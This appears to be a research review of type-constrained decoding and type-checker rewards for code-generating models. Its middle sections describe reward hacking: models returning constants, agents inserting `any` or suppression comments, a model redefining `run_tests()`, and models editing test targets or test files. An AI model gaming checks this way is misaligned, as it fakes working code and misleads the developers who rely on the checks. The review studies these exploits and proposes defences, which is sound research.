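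*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis*, a 2025 paper on a system that shows its type reasoning to the model as the model writes code, argues that constrained decoding only excludes ill-typed programs. According to the paper, constrained decoding doesn't teach the model the type system and may even worsen the mix of well-typed programs it writes.

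Passing the type checker is only weak evidence that a program is correct, and both methods weaken it further by selecting programs for passing. Under a sound constrainer, practically every finished program passes, whether or not it solves the task, so running the official compiler afterwards mainly tests the constrainer. A model trained on the checker's verdict still fails sometimes, but a pass becomes weaker evidence as training succeeds. Judging whether the code works requires evidence that neither method used, such as tests.

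### Agents and `any` in real projects

Coding agents add `any` more often than humans do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from agents and humans. On average, an agent's pull request added `any` 2.16 times and a human's added it 0.24 times.

In a study of TypeScript pull requests that concerned types, coding agents used more casts and more non-null assertions than humans did. A non-null assertion is a `!` that the programmer adds to assure the compiler that a value isn't missing. The agents were Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The study started from a public dataset with 33,596 TypeScript pull requests by agents and 5,080 by humans. A search for type-related words and code patterns reduced these to 1,083 and 655. One language model then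 judged whether each pull request concerned types, and a second reviewed that judgement, which left 545 by agents and 269 by humans.

The difference is statistically significant, but its standardised size is modest (Cohen's d = 0.32). Together with the means, this implies a standard deviation of about 6, so some pull requests probably added many `any`s while most added few or none. The counts are per pull request, not per line, and agents may have made larger changes or worked on different tasks. Among the agents, Cursor added 2.46 `any`s for each one it removed, while Copilot removed more than it added.

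Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents prioritize successful compilation over type safety. Their data are consistent with this but do not show that training rewards caused it, because the study did not compare models before and after training, or models trained with different rewards. Agents could have learned this from human code. An agent that runs the compiler and edits its code until the errors disappear would also tend to keep `any`, even if its training had not involved a type checker.

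Bypassing the type checker is sometimes legitimate. In *AGENTICTYPER*, Pohle (2026) had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 add type information to two old JavaScript projects with 81,000 lines in total. He told them to insert the suppression comment `@ts-expect-error` wherever they could not resolve an error without changing what the program did. The agents dealt with all 633 initial errors in 20 minutes but left about 409 of these comments, of which Pohle considered 383 necessary and 26 avoidable. The compiler's final "no errors" result therefore depended largely on suppression. Pohle's system compared the JavaScript produced before and after each edit to make sure that the agents changed only types.

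### How readily models learn exploits

Biagiola and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training with a type checker. They attribute a fall in Gemma 2 2B's functional correctness to a reward that favoured well-typed but wrong programs. They don't report how many of these programs were constants, contained casts or were genuine attempts with bugs, so the result doesn't show which exploits, if any, the model learned.

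Models have also exploited other automatic checks that ignore all or part of the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets a written specification. Some specifications were too weak. For a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that returned a constant passed. The model's programs quickly became short and repetitive. The reward also gave partial credit for programs that built but failed verification, and the model drifted towards templates that built without verifying. A type signature is a much weaker specification than most of those in Dafny, so a type-checker reward should be at least as easy to satisfy.

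A small reward for code that runs can have a similar effect. In *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models in less common programming languages, Qwen 3 4B received a reward of 0.2 for a Lua program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training. The model often wrote that it was giving a "draft", followed by a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". In the React experiment by Yang and colleagues, the code for one blank page passed the compile check even though it contained two unterminated strings and an unclosed component.

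Most experiments on reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task, use tests as the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with GRPO. A solution earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The environment deliberately let the program redefine `run_tests()`, the function that ran the tests. In earlier runs of this environment, without prompts to cheat or examples of cheating, the model exploited this flaw in 0.09% of attempts before training and about 79% after 200 steps.

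EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more trouble producing exploits. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed test program. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between results on the flawed and secure tests grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of this gap came from genuine but buggy attempts that the flawed tests accepted.

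The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked to find exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 32B succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen under 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise a tendency to exploit from one problem to another.

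That can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues' model also belongs to the Qwen 3 family. The design of the environments may matter more. Redefining `run_tests()` worked on every problem in Wong and colleagues' environment, so each success made the model more likely to use the same trick on other problems. In EleutherAI's environment, an exploit that worked on one problem usually failed on the next. A type checker is more like Wong and colleagues' environment, since a constant or a cast can pass it on almost any task.

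Models that share a loophole don't always learn to exploit it. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and they could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated about 60% of the time, always by changing the target to a value it could reach. This resembles loosening a signature, because it makes the problem easier without changing the test.

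Most of the other models started cheating after fine-tuning on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and eventually did so in 96% of its answers. Constrained decoding does not itself change the model, but it could contribute to the same problem if developers fine-tuned a model on its output, because those programs would have been selected only for being well-typed.

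### Why rare exploits can spread

Training can amplify an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how an exploit's starting frequency affects how quickly training amplifies it. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. The table shows how often each word tested appeared before training and how many training steps passed before it appeared in half of all stories.

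| Rewarded word | Before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. With 128 stories per step, a word with a frequency of 0.16% would initially appear about once every five steps, which was enough for the rise to begin.

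The difficulty of the visible task also affected how quickly the model learned to use a secretly rewarded word. In further experiments, the word was "silver", and the visible task was to follow rules such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the model earned visible reward only for following every rule, which it almost never did. It took 47 to 51 steps when following one easy rule was enough, and 77 when the model got credit for each of seven rules and could keep improving. As with the reward ladders, the smaller reward drives training when the main one hardly varies.

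Wong and colleagues also found less reward hacking when they included easier programming problems. Their model was solving about 35% of problems when its use of the exploit began to rise sharply. At that rate, trying to solve a problem earned an average test reward of about 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.05, while a successful exploit earned the full 3.0.

A type-checker reward usually gives cheating a much smaller advantage. Judging by the compile rates given earlier, an honest attempt at a HumanEval task would earn 0.92 on average for Gemma 2 2B and 0.98 for Qwen2.5 32B, against 1 for `return 0`, so a model that already writes well-typed code gains little from trivial programs. Prime Intellect's hidden word, in contrast, earned its bonus every time. The rates for the hidden word and for overwritten tests therefore probably overstate how fast a model would learn to use `any` or `@ts-ignore` when rewarded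 by a type checker on ordinary tasks.

The advantage is much larger on tasks where honest programs rarely pass. Biagiola and colleagues trained only on tasks where the constrainer had accepted fewer than one in ten of the model's programs. On these tasks, the model's usual honest attempts would have earned less than 0.1 on average, while a constant would have earned 1. Strict type systems such as Rust's could create similar conditions for weak models.

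### Banning escape hatches

A developer can prevent the model from writing `as any` by deleting the cast from the forms that the constrainer's parser accepts. Every partial program that the parser accepts can still be completed, because Mündler and colleagues' proof completes expressions with literals and does not need casts. However, the constrainer then rejects some correct programs, which could lead the model to write worse code if it relies on casts in correct programs.

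For a reward, the equivalent is to give zero to any program that contains an escape hatch, just as *Kevin* gave zero to GPU code that called the reference library. Total TypeScript notes that rules for ESLint, a widely used linter, can forbid `any`. Searching for the word is not enough. `JSON.parse`, a built-in function that converts text to data, returns a value of type `any`, so the following function type-checks without containing the word or a cast:

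```ts
function median(values: number[]): number {
  return JSON.parse("{}");
}
```

It returns an empty object instead of a number. A dependable ban has to examine the inferred types as well as the text.

A complete ban on `any` and suppression comments also rejects good code. Total TypeScript describes advanced cases where `any` is the right choice, such as a type that must match functions with any parameters. In Pohle's task, most suppression comments were necessary. These cases should be rare in short functions like those in HumanEval, so a ban would reject little good code there.

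A reduced reward for programs that pass with a suppression comment can fail to discourage such comments under GRPO. Suppose these programs earn 0.5 instead of 1. If two of eight attempts pass with a comment and the other six fail, GRPO gives the two an advantage of +1.73, the same as without the penalty, because it rescales the rewards. To prevent this, programs with suppression comments must score no higher than ill-typed programs.

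*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, lowers the reward on the tokens where an agent takes a shortcut. Applied to a suppression comment, this would discourage the comment without lowering the reward for the rest of the program. Either kind of penalty needs an accurate detector, and Wong and colleagues found that models can learn exploits that a detector misses.

Banning one way of passing the checker can also make a model more likely to use another. When Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", the model adopted "silver" faster, even though the word breaks that rule, because the rule also made the visible reward harder to improve. Banning casts could similarly make it harder for programs that attempt the task to pass the type checker, while `return 0` would pass as easily as before. Instructions may not help either. When the 1-billion-parameter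 model was told not to write about metals, its use of "silver" rose at step 41 instead of step 64.

### Fixing the signature and the settings

Looser signatures and settings are easier to prevent. The developer can supply the signature in the prompt, as both TypeScript experiments did, and check that the finished program still contains it. The reward should come from a compiler run that uses the developer's settings file, which the model should not be able to edit. Stricter settings also help. With `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` turned on, TypeScript rejects the example that returns `sorted[0]`.

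When agents work on whole projects, every file that affects the verdict needs the same protection. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, found that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before its developers added defences. The system now withholds the tests until grading and reverts any changes to them. It could restore compiler settings in the same way.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a "hack agent" to search a language model's training environments for exploits until the agent found no more. Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses in settings files and bans before training starts. But if the type checker were the only check, the search would never finish, because `return 0` would still pass after every other exploit was fixed.

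### Adding tests

Only a check on behaviour can rule out programs that just return a constant. For a type-checker reward, the most direct fix is the gate described earlier, under which `return 0` gets no more reward than an ill-typed program. The tests need enough variety that no constant passes them all, and the model must not be able to read or change them. Even then, training favours programs that pass these particular tests, so the developer needs a second set, never used in training, to find out whether the model has learned to solve the tasks.

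Tests cannot guide type-constrained decoding token by token, because they need a program that runs. They can still reject finished programs and trigger another attempt. Since the constrainer doesn't use the tests, the first attempt's test result is independent evidence of whether the program works. Retrying until a program passes doesn't change the model's parameters, but it makes the result less independent, because the accepted program may have passed by luck.

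## What does type-constrained decoding do to functional correctness?

Two studies tested the same TypeScript constrainer on the same six models. Pass@1 rose in every test by Mündler and colleagues but fell in every test by Biagiola and colleagues. The main difference is how they used the constrainer. Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constrainer only to regenerate the rest, while Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program.

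### Gains from regenerating only the failures

Mündler and colleagues used three tasks. In synthesis, the model writes a function from a description and a signature. In translation, it rewrites a working Python function in TypeScript. In repair, it receives a program that failed to compile and the compiler's error message, then writes the program again. The repair task used every program that failed to compile in the six models' synthesis runs, 292 for HumanEval and 248 for MBPP. All models sampled at temperature 1.

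The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, first without and then with type constraints.

| Model | Synthesis | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 → 30.2 | 50.2 → 53.9 | 11.6 → 20.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 → 58.3 | 73.7 → 78.3 | 24.0 → 34.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 → 71.2 | 86.6 → 87.7 | 38.4 → 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 → 81.8 | 92.1 → 93.9 | 65.4 → 71.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 → 71.1 | 88.7 → 90.1 | 47.6 → 50.7 |
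| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 → 43.4 | 58.6 → 63.5 | 17.5 → 27.4 |

Across both benchmarks, type-constrained decoding raised pass@1 by an average of 3.5% in synthesis, 5.0% in translation and 37.0% in repair. These are relative increases; in percentage points, the averages are about 1.9, 3.2 and 7.6.

Compilation errors fell much more, by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP in synthesis. A perfect syntax constraint would have prevented only 9% and 5% of them. But many of the regenerated programs compiled and still failed their tests. When Gemma 2 2B regenerated 103 HumanEval programs, 59 more compiled but only about 7 were correct.

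The gains depend on the design of the experiment, under which pass@1 could not fall even if the constrainer was poor. For each task, the model first wrote a program without constraints. If the program compiled, it counted as the result for both methods. If it did not, the model wrote another one under constraint, and this second program counted as the result for type-constrained decoding. Because programs that don't compile count as incorrect, the replacement could turn a failure into a success but never the reverse.

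Mündler and colleagues chose this design to imitate a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript. The imitation is accurate for the programs they kept, because a complete constrainer would accept every token of a program that compiles and so leave it unchanged. The regenerated programs came from the real, incomplete constrainer, and a complete one might have done better on them. The design can also be used in practice, by compiling each program first and turning on the constraints only if compilation fails.

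### The missing comparison with an ordinary retry

In this design, type-constrained decoding gets a second attempt at every program that fails to compile, and unconstrained decoding does not. In synthesis, across both benchmarks, Gemma 2 27B wrote 35 programs that failed to compile. After regeneration with type constraints, 26 compiled and 17 passed their tests. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 36 programs that failed to compile, of which 21 compiled and 15 passed after regeneration. Because the models sample at random, some of these programs would also have compiled on a second attempt without constraints.

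A fair test would let the model regenerate the same 35 programs without constraints in the same total time. If about 17 passed, the constraints would have added nothing beyond the extra attempt. Constrained decoding takes longer per program, so the same time would allow slightly more than one unconstrained retry for each. Mündler and colleagues did not report this comparison, so their gains combine the effect of the constraints with the effect of trying again.

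The repair results give some evidence that the constraints contribute to functional correctness. Gemma 2 2B first attempted 292 repairs of HumanEval programs without constraints. Of these, 11.6% passed and 194 did not compile. The published percentages imply that when those 194 were retried with constraints, 27 (14%) passed. An unconstrained retry would probably have passed less than 11.6% of the time, because the first attempt had already failed on these cases. CodeLlama 34B also did better on its second attempts, of which 19% passed, compared with 17.5% of its first.

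The same calculation is inconclusive for the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B. It passed on 65% of its first repairs and 47% of its constrained second attempts, but the second rate could be lower simply because the remaining cases were harder.

### Constraining every program

Biagiola and colleagues ran the six models on HumanEval at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with ten runs for each combination. They also ran the weakest and the strongest model on MBPP. In total the models wrote about 104,000 programs, half of them with constrained decoding throughout. The researchers stopped each attempt after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens and counted unfinished programs as incorrect.

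Unconstrained decoding had the higher average pass rate in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature. The difference ranged from 1.4 to 10.0 percentage points, averaged 5.5, and was statistically significant in 22 combinations. The table shows a selection of the pass rates in percent, with the unconstrained result first in each pair.

| Model and benchmark | Temperature | Passed tests | Type-checked | Constrained attempts that hit the token / time limit |
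|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 0.1 | 35.7 / 32.0 | 91.8 / 90.7 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 1.0 | 28.5 / 26.6 | 83.3 / 87.6 | 2.3 / 7.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 0.1 | 50.4 / 44.9 | 87.1 / 86.0 | 6.7 / 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, HumanEval | 0.1 | 70.4 / 67.6 | 98.3 / 94.6 | 2.4 / 2.4 |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 1.0 | 40.8 / 39.4 | 85.5 / 92.0 | 3.2 / 3.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 1.0 | 71.2 / 61.8 | 96.0 / 91.3 | 1.6 / 5.3 |
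| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 0.1 | 82.3 / 72.3 | 98.1 / 90.9 | 2.5 / 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 0.1 | 79.5 / 70.1 | 96.4 / 87.5 | 2.5 / 2.3 |

Both studies tested HumanEval synthesis at temperature 1, so their results can be compared directly.

| Model | Unconstrained, Mündler | Unconstrained, Biagiola | Constrained after a failure, Mündler | Always constrained, Biagiola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 26.6 |
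| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 39.4 |

The two studies' unconstrained scores differ by at most 2.6 points, while the constrained scores are 2.8 to 9.3 points lower when the constrainer is always on. The models therefore scored similarly in both studies without the constrainer, and the results differ only where the studies used it differently. The constrainer does more harm to programs that would have compiled anyway than good to the others.

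For the stronger models, the constraints even reduced the share of programs that type-checked. The constrainer is sound, but it guarantees only that finished programs type-check, and some attempts never finished because they hit a limit or the constrainer crashed. Biagiola and colleagues report that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B later reduced such crashes by about 3 percentage points, so bugs in the constrainer caused part of this model's decline.

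Unfinished programs account for only part of the loss in correctness. At temperature 0.1, 84% of Qwen2.5 32B's well-typed HumanEval programs were correct without constraints and 80% with them. For DeepSeek Coder 33B at temperature 1, the figures were 74% and 68%. Some programs that finished and type-checked under constraints were wrong where the unconstrained model would have been right. Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.1 is an exception, with 72% in both cases, which suggests that unfinished programs caused most of its small loss.

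### Incompleteness bias

A complete constrainer could not have caused these losses, except through time limits. Nagy and colleagues proved that such a constrainer never makes a valid program less likely, and every program that passes the tests is valid. The distortion from masking can reduce the improvement but can't turn it into a loss. When pass@1 falls, the constrainer must have rejected correct programs, run too slowly or crashed.

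Biagiola and colleagues concentrate on the rejected programs. They define the model language L_M as the set of programs that the model writes with more than negligible probability. An incomplete constrainer does its damage in the set

(L_M ∩ L_T) \ L_C,

which contains the valid programs that the model tends to write and the constrainer forbids. Incompleteness bias is the resulting distortion, because the model has to replace these programs with others that it considers less likely.

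Incompleteness therefore matters only when the constrainer rejects valid code that the model would otherwise write. For example, a constrainer that supports only Java 8 would reject many valid Java 25 programs, but this would not affect a model trained only on Java 8, because it would never write them.

With Gemma 2 2B, the TypeScript constrainer rejected 23% of compiling programs, but the model's pass rate on HumanEval fell by only 2 to 4 points. The drop was small because more than half of the model's well-typed programs are wrong even without the constraint, and the constrained model can sometimes solve the same task in another way.

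### How a blocked helper function becomes `isNaN`

The rejected programs include the palindrome example given earlier, in which Gemma 2 2B called `isNaN` after the constrainer blocked `isPalindrome`. The task is to count the even and the odd palindromes from 1 to n, where a palindrome is a number that reads the same backwards. In simplified form, the program begins like this:

```ts
function even_odd_palindrome(n: number): [number, number] {
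  let even = 0;
  let odd = 0;
  for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    if (is
```

Without constraints, the model completes `is` as `isPalindrome(i)`. The constrainer allows `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts with those letters, but blocks the rest of the name. The model can't delete `is`, so it has to use a function that is already defined, and it uses `isNaN`. That function tests for the value JavaScript uses for failed calculations. The loop variable is always an ordinary number, so the test is always false. If the rest of the loop stays the same, neither counter increases and the function returns `[0, 0]` for every n. In other attempts, the forced `isNaN` led the model to repeat the same text until it reached a limit.

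This is the same problem as `matrix_power` in the AdapTrack example, where an acceptable beginning led to a bad ending. Backtracking to the point before `is` would let the model write the palindrome test directly inside the loop, but it still wouldn't allow the program the model would have written without the constraint.

### How unlikely the constrained programs are

If the constrainer pushes the model towards programs it would rarely write, those programs should have low probabilities under the original model. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with the normalised negative log-likelihood. For a program of n tokens, where p(tᵢ) is the original model's probability for the i-th token, it is

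−(1/n) × (log p(t₁) + … + log p(tₙ)),

and a higher value means that the model considers the program less likely. For each task, they compared the ten constrained programs with the ten unconstrained ones.

At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely on 22% of tasks, averaged over models and benchmarks, and more likely on 2%. The share of tasks where they were less likely was highest for Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, at 33%. At temperature 1, the averages were 16% and 1%. The difference is probably smaller because sampling at the higher temperature already includes more unlikely tokens. Attempts that ran into a limit were the least likely.

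On tasks where both methods produced a correct program, the likelihoods were practically the same. Biagiola and colleagues take this as evidence that the incomplete constrainer causes most of the difference.

The likelihoods show how often the constrainer and the model disagree, but they don't prove by themselves that the constrainer is often at fault. A complete constrainer would also force the model to write less likely programs whenever it blocked a real type error. The rejected programs that compile are better evidence that the constrainer is often wrong.

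### A greedy test of the same constrainer

The AdapTrack experiments by Li and colleagues included a more direct test, which used the same TypeScript constrainer with four smaller models and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A complete constrainer, meaning one that never rejects a valid program, would leave a greedy program that passes its tests unchanged. If a model solves a task without constraints but fails it with them, the failure therefore comes from a shortcoming in the constrainer.

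Greedy pass@1 was lower with constrained decoding in five of eight comparisons. Most of the losses were small, but StarCoder2 7B fell from 56.7% to 52.1% on MBPP and CodeLlama 7B from 48.7% to 45.9%. Li and colleagues also blame the losses on the constrainer's limitations. In one of the other three, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B rose from 36.4% to 60.0% on MBPP. This jump is hard to interpret because the same model gained only 2 points when it had three random attempts at each task.

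Random sampling gave different results. The table shows them for HumanEval, with the unconstrained percentage first. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three random attempts is correct, and pass@20 is the same for twenty attempts.

| Model | Greedy pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4 / 64.2 | 63.1 / 70.7 | 90.6 / 89.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 44.7 / 47.2 | 46.5 / 51.9 | 77.4 / 78.6 |
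| StarCoder2 7B | 37.7 / 37.1 | 28.0 / 37.7 | 57.9 / 68.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 34.0 / 34.6 | 32.2 / 35.2 | 61.6 / 65.4 |

Constraints raised pass@3 for all four models on both benchmarks, by 2 to 11 points. This conflicts with what Biagiola and colleagues found, even though both studies used the constrainer for every program. The models may explain part of the difference. Random sampling hurt these smaller models badly, so the constrainer could prevent many of the errors it caused. Without constraints, three random attempts by StarCoder2 7B were less likely to include a correct program than a single greedy one. Li and colleagues also fixed several bugs in the constrainer, made it faster, and restarted an attempt when checking one token took more than a minute.

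With twenty attempts, unconstrained decoding did better than type-constrained decoding in three of the eight comparisons, two of them with Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. A random type error is unlikely to recur in all twenty attempts, but the constrainer blocks the same valid programs every time.

### One forbidden space

Biagiola and colleagues then measured the effect of incompleteness. They used TOML, a simple configuration file format, because they could build a complete constrainer for its grammar and remove features one at a time. The models had to write 100 TOML documents from written specifications, with ten runs at temperature 0.1 and limits of 512 tokens and 60 seconds. The table shows the percentage that matched the reference document exactly.

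| Decoding method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Dotted keys forbidden | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Space before `=` forbidden | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete constrainer helped the weakest model, Gemma 2 2B, most because about 41% of its unconstrained documents were invalid. Excluding timeouts, the 80-billion-parameter model made syntax errors in only 0.2% of cases, and it gained nothing. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid documents out of 1,000, but 66 of them defined the same key twice, which a grammar can't detect, so the constrainer had few errors to prevent.

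Forbidding comments or dotted keys (a shorthand for nested entries) did no harm. But forbidding the space before the equals sign in `port = 80` cut the largest model's exact matches from 62.5% to 1.9%, even though `port= 80` means the same thing. About 97% of attempts ran into a limit. Gemma 2 2B reached the token limit in 62.5% of its attempts. Qwen2.5 32B was barely affected, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model adapts.

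The space is optional in TOML, but people nearly always write it, and models have learned to do the same. Calling a helper function before defining it is a similar habit in TypeScript. The damage from a missing feature therefore depends on how likely the model is to use it, which a designer can't judge from the language's specification.

The abstract's warning that incompleteness can reduce correctness by up to 97% refers to this one result, which comes from a deliberately damaged grammar and a 60-second limit. It therefore isn't an estimate of the TypeScript constrainer's effect. The largest relative loss with that constrainer was about 14%, for Gemma 2 9B at temperature 0.1.

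Biagiola and colleagues still advise designers to put soundness before completeness, because without soundness the guarantee is lost. They suggest reducing the bias by supporting more of the language or by fine-tuning the model to fit the constrainer, which the next section covers. When *AGDecode*'s solver can't determine whether a token is safe, *AGDecode* can either reject the token, which preserves soundness, or continue speculatively and decide once more of the program exists.

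### Weak models and unfamiliar languages

Research on other kinds of constraint also suggests that masking is not harmful in itself. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models on constraints that fix the format of an answer, exclude invalid answers or guide the reasoning. They found that most of the apparent harm came from comparing different prompts and output formats, and that a constraint's effect depended on its type and on which outputs it removed. Differences in format don't explain the TypeScript losses, because both methods there completed the same functions, but the losses are consistent with the finding that the effect depends on which outputs a constraint removes.

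Weak models make the most errors that constraints can prevent, but constraints can't make a model understand the task. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks that required structured output, such as function calls, and scored format and content separately. Constraints eliminated malformed output but left content errors, the number of which depended on model size. Similarly, when CodeLlama 34B wrote TypeScript at temperature 1, constraints increased the number of programs that type-checked but not the number that passed the tests.

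A capable model can perform like a weak one when it writes in an unfamiliar language. Li and colleagues, who designed the game-scripting language sLua, compared Qwen2.5 Coder 32B using constrained decoding with the same model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it. Neither model could have learned sLua in training, so the prompts included a description of the language and some examples. Each request required four abilities for a game character and up to four related effects, all of which had to work together. If each of eight scripts had a 10% chance of containing an error, only 43% of sets would be error-free.

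The constrained model completed the most sets and had the best overall scores. It failed only when it didn't finish within 1,500 tokens. The unconstrained models typically used variables that didn't exist or made syntax errors. When both models could correct a failed script, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced slightly more sets of the highest quality (38 out of 80, compared with 33 for the constrained model). Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the scoring, and no tests checked the scripts' behaviour, so these results are better evidence of validity than of correctness.

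### Stronger models and stricter languages

Strong models now have little trouble with short TypeScript functions, but they still struggle with larger tasks in Rust. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven recent models on translating C libraries into Rust and on using library functions that had recently changed. Without compiler feedback, 46% to 90% of the programs failed to compile. For Claude Opus 4.8, 52% failed to compile in each task, and only 32% of its translations passed their tests.

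A constrainer for Rust would therefore have many errors to prevent, even with the best models. None exists, so nobody has measured its effect on correctness. Indirect evidence comes from the feedback system by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, which reports errors while the model is still writing. With this system, an average of 13% of programs failed to compile, compared with 21% when the model received feedback only on finished files. It also had the best test results in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task. Early detection seems to help strong models, but here the model could read the error message and rewrite earlier lines, which token-by-token blocking doesn't allow.

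Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, also let the model revise its code. Their system checks the program at the end of each statement, block or function and goes back if it finds an error. With Qwen3 4B and the same limit on generated tokens as ordinary retries, it raised the share of C-to-Rust translations that compiled from 72% to 82%. The share of JavaScript-to-TypeScript translations that passed the type checker and a rule requiring type annotations rose from 33% to 46%. However, the TypeScript programs had no tests, and the results of Biagiola and colleagues show that the share of well-typed programs can be higher while fewer programs are correct.

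## What does training on a type-checker reward do to functional correctness?

Besides testing type-constrained decoding, Biagiola and colleagues trained two of their six models with a type checker's verdict as the reward. When decoding without constraints, both models wrote more well-typed programs than before training. The share of correct programs fell by 2 to 3 percentage points for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger one. Most other researchers have added a second source of reward because they expected that a model would otherwise write useless programs that compile, as happened in several experiments without one.

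### RLCF, a compiler and a reference solution

Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, trained small models to write Java. Their method, RLCF, came a year after CompCoder and used a real compiler for a typed language. They rejected rewarding compilation alone after a thought experiment, reasoning that many ridiculous programs compile and that a model could avoid errors by ending the program at once.

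RLCF gives −1 to a program that does not compile. Jain and colleagues used the standard Java compiler with ErrorProne, a plug-in that looks for likely bugs, and also penalised unused variables. They truncated each faulty program at its first error and placed the penalty there. If the model calls `content.append(...)` and `content` has no such method, training penalises the call and the code before it, but not the lines that follow.

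A program that compiles goes to a discriminator, a second network that compares it with a reference solution. The discriminator scores how likely each of the two programs is to be the reference, without being told which one is. The reward is

tanh(score of the model's program − score of the reference),

which lies between −1 and 1. An empty method compiles but usually looks nothing like the reference, so it should earn close to −1. RLCF also applies a KL penalty at every token.

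Training used 75,000 Java programs and no tests. Given a program up to the start of a method, the model wrote the method's body. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on part of MBJP, a Java version of MBPP, and tested it on the rest. The table shows percentages before and after RLCF.

| Model | Compiles at first attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 60.7 → 71.8 | 4.5 → 5.1 | 11.3 → 13.4 |
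| CodeT5 770M | 56.4 → 62.7 | 4.2 → 6.3 | 9.3 → 16.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 44.4 → 53.1 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 7.2 → 10.8 |

Correctness rose for all three models, but the models are weak and the numbers are small. The pass@100 figures are consistent with a test set of 194 problems. If that is the size, CodeGen solved four more problems than before, CodeT5 fourteen more and GPT-2 seven more. For CodeGen and GPT-2, pass@1 rose proportionally less than the compile rate, so the share of compiling programs that passed the tests fell from 7.5% to 7.1% for CodeGen and from 4.2% to 3.8% for GPT-2. CodeT5's share rose from 7.4% to 10.1%.

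Part of the gain came from training on more Java. When Jain and colleagues continued CodeGen's ordinary training on the same programs, without compiler feedback, pass@1 reached 5.2%, slightly above RLCF's 5.1%. RLCF did better than continued training when CodeGen had a hundred attempts, and clearly better for CodeT5 (6.3% against 4.7% at pass@1).

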